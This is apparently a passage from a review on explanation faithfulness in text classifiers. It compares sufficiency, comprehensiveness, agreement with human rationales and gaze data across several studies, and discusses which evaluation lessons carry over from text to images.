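*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses an artificial example to show that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Probabilities are scaled so that the full input gives 1. One pair of features gives 0.35 alone, and the rest of the input gives 0.25 without it. For another pair, these figures are 0.30 and 0.05. The first pair is better on sufficiency (0.65 against 0.70, where lower is better), and the second is better on comprehensiveness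 (0.95 against 0.75, where higher is better). Shanklin and colleagues argue that such measures test different claims about the model, so evaluators have to justify their choice of measure by the explanation's purpose.

### Plausible words that the model may not need

DeYoung and colleagues compared three ways of scoring words for the same trained classifiers: attention weights, gradients and LIME, which alters the text many times and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs. The table shows two of the seven datasets, with random scores as a baseline.

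| Word scores | Reviews: agreement with people | Reviews: comprehensiveness | Reviews: sufficiency | e-SNLI: agreement with people | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

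On movie reviews, attention weights agreed best with people. LIME's agreement with people was barely above random, but it did best on both measures of faithfulness. On e-SNLI, LIME did best on every measure, and the words with the most attention supported the prediction less well than random words did. A ranking by human agreement may therefore match a ranking by faithfulness on one dataset and reverse it on another. LIME's success on faithfulness is partly expected, because it builds its scores from a similar kind of test.

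Attention had the highest agreement with the human highlights on five of the seven datasets, and DeYoung and colleagues conclude that it may be plausible without being faithful. Two of those five results are doubtful because they may come from tied attention weights. On the medical articles, attention scored 0.506 and a random baseline scored 0.014, yet removing the words with the most attention had no more effect than removing random ones. If all the words had the same weight, the area under a straight line joining the ends of the precision-recall curve would be (1 + 0.014)/2, or 0.507. The result on the Wikipedia questions, 0.525, is also close to what ties would produce.

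In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) asked two language models to label texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, quote the words they relied on, and write an explanation. The models wrote the explanation in the language of the text in one condition and in English in the other. In both conditions, the quoted words came from the original text.

For Hindi sentence pairs, asking Qwen2.5-7B to explain in English raised the overlap between its quotations and people's rationales from 0.417 to 0.467. But the share of cases in which masking the quoted words changed the predicted label fell from 72% to 46%. Accuracy hardly changed. Across all 24 combinations of task, language and model, masking the quotations changed fewer predictions when the explanation was in English, while overlap with people's rationales rose in 16.

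Banerjee and colleagues conclude that English explanations cite evidence that looks convincing but matters less to the model. However, the quoted words alone also preserved the Hindi predictions more often, in 39% of cases instead of 25%. Both changes would also occur if the predictions had become harder to change by masking, whichever words were masked. Masking the same number of random words would help distinguish the two interpretations.

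Their examples also include a case where the overlap is low even though the model made no error. To verify that Cairo is the capital of Egypt, the model quoted only "its capital is Cairo", and masking those words changed its answer. The human rationale reasonably included the preceding sentence too, because it introduces Egypt and shows what "its" refers to, so the overlap was only 0.33.

### Highlighting and gaze on the same texts

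Pappas and Popescu-Belis (2016), in *Human versus Machine Attention in Document Classification*, published a crowdsourced dataset for comparing human and model attention to text. Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2020), in *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, later applied the approach of VQA-HAT to Yelp reviews on a large scale. Online workers decided whether a review was positive or negative and highlighted the words behind their decision. The study compared these human attention maps with networks' attention weights by the words selected, their parts of speech, and how much their sentiment depended on context. Networks that read the text in both directions had the attention most similar to people's.

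*Eyes Don't Lie* (Alaçam, Hoeken and Zarrieß, 2024) compares highlighting with gaze, using data on both from the same 43 students. The students read 90 German sentences while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. After each sentence, they rated how hateful it was and clicked the words that contributed most to their rating. The table shows the average Pearson correlation of each reference with word scores from a hate speech detector.

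| Human reference | Input × gradient | Gradient | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked words | 0.335 | 0.298 | 0.077 |
| Time spent looking at each word | 0.257 | 0.228 | 0.038 |
| Number of fixations on each word | 0.249 | 0.221 | 0.035 |

All three methods agreed better with clicks than with gaze, and they ranked in the same order against both references. The choice of method made a larger difference than the choice of reference. Shapley values, which average a word's effect over many combinations of other words, did not agree with either clicks or gaze.

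Gaze can be as good a record of human judgment even when it agrees less with the model. Alaçam and colleagues trained classifiers to predict each student's rating from the sentence, with or without that student's gaze or clicks. With text features from the hate speech detector, gaze raised the F1 score from 0.63 to 0.69, and clicks raised it to 0.66. With features from an ordinary language model, clicks helped more, raising the score from 0.56 to 0.65, while gaze raised it to 0.59. The gaze scores are slightly inflated because they are for the best of several gaze measures.

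In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) used webcams to track people's gaze as they looked for the answer to a question in an English, Spanish or German paragraph. The reference was the answer, two or three words that other people had marked. Viewing times separated these words from the rest with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.59 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Part of the mismatch comes from the webcams, which were much less accurate for people wearing glasses. But people also have to read the words around an answer to recognize it, and the reference leaves those words out.

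Even so, gaze and marked answers often led to similar conclusions about explanation methods. Brandl and colleagues ranked five methods against both references for each of four models in three languages, and the two rankings correlated significantly in nine of the 12 cases (0.52 to 0.97). However, attention in a model's first layer tended to rank higher against gaze, so a researcher choosing between attention and gradients could reach a different conclusion with gaze than with marked answers.

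*Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks* found lower correlations with gaze for a decoder, in which each word can draw only on earlier words, than for an encoder, which uses the words on both sides. This fits the result for Yelp reviews and suggests that agreement with readers depends partly on how a network receives the text.

### Keeping human judgment out of faithfulness tests

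Jacovi and Goldberg reject using human judgments and labels to test faithfulness. They also reject tests that measure whether explanations help people make better decisions. Their example is an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the system reached its answers.

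Comprehensiveness and sufficiency avoid these objections because they compare a model only with itself. But they rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call, without endorsing it, the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. This assumption fails in the film example because the effect of one word depends on which others remain. Removing "moving" lowers the model's score by 0.10, while removing all three highlighted words lowers it by 0.60.

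The argument does not hold when researchers plant a cue, such as the colored squares on handwritten digits, because they then know part of what the model uses and can check an explanation against it. Human rationales don't give them this knowledge about an ordinary model.

Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to pass every test of faithfulness. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must be wrong for some inputs, and counterexamples are always easy to find. They propose measuring *how* faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. A method might be reliable enough for movie reviews but not for answering questions.

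Plausibility is still useful. Someone who asks a model whether a drug worked in a trial may mainly want the passage that reports the result, to check the answer. A passage that doctors would choose helps with this even if the model reached its answer another way. For this use, overlap with human rationales is a reasonable measure. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, this overlap had a rank correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings of how convincing the explanations were.

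### Which lessons carry over to images

Text is divided into meaningful units, which Das and colleagues found lacking in images when they tried to define an image's necessary region. The nine words of the film example have only 511 possible selections, compared with about 10⁵⁹ for a 14 × 14 grid, so a researcher could test every selection of words and find the smallest necessary one. Clear word boundaries also remove errors from imprecise drawing. Mohseni and Ragan had two engineers and two physicians highlight words in newsgroup posts, and these highlights needed no trimming, unlike the drawings on photographs.

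However, word boundaries don't determine how much text to mark. Annotators have to mark "not good" as a unit, and the highlights in several ERASER datasets are whole sentences, so a model that selects only the decisive phrase has low word overlap with them. Outlines of whole objects cause the same problem in images.

Removing evidence creates different artifacts in text and images. A word can be deleted outright, while a hidden image region has to be filled with something, such as black, blur or random pixels. But deleting a word can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "not" disappears, and keeping only the top words leaves a list unlike anything in the training data. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) therefore also uses "soft" versions of both measures. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the soft versions randomly remove some of these numbers, depending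 on the word's importance score, instead of the whole word. Advice about fill colors applies only to images, but comparing the result with random removal is equally necessary for both.

Text has no exact equivalent of center bias, since important words don't tend to appear in the middle, but other regularities can have the same effect. People who judge reviews will highlight "wonderful" and "boring" almost wherever they occur, so a fixed list of such words might agree well with their rationales without any information about the model. ERASER's random baseline does not control for this, just as a random map does not control for center bias. A stricter baseline would score each word by how often people highlighted it in other texts. Explanation methods may also favor certain words or positions. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests for this using models that should not have learned to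 link either to a label.

Gaze on text also follows the order of reading. Readers pass through unimportant words on the way to important ones, and they may stop once they have found what they need. In the English texts that Brandl and colleagues used, answers near the end were harder to recover from gaze, probably because people had read everything before them. When the answer came early, readers paid little attention to much of the paragraph, and the answer stood out. People viewing images follow no such fixed path, so correcting for word position would not help with photographs. For both text and images, researchers can instead measure gaze habits on other material and subtract them, as Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues did with radiologists' average gaze.

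Exhaustive rationales like ERASER's would also be useful for images. VQA-HAT and ClickMe let people stop after marking one region that supports the answer. Asking them to mark every such region would reduce the penalty for models that use a different valid one. The annotations would still omit evidence that people don't notice, and marking everything is harder in a photograph because people can't go through it word by word.
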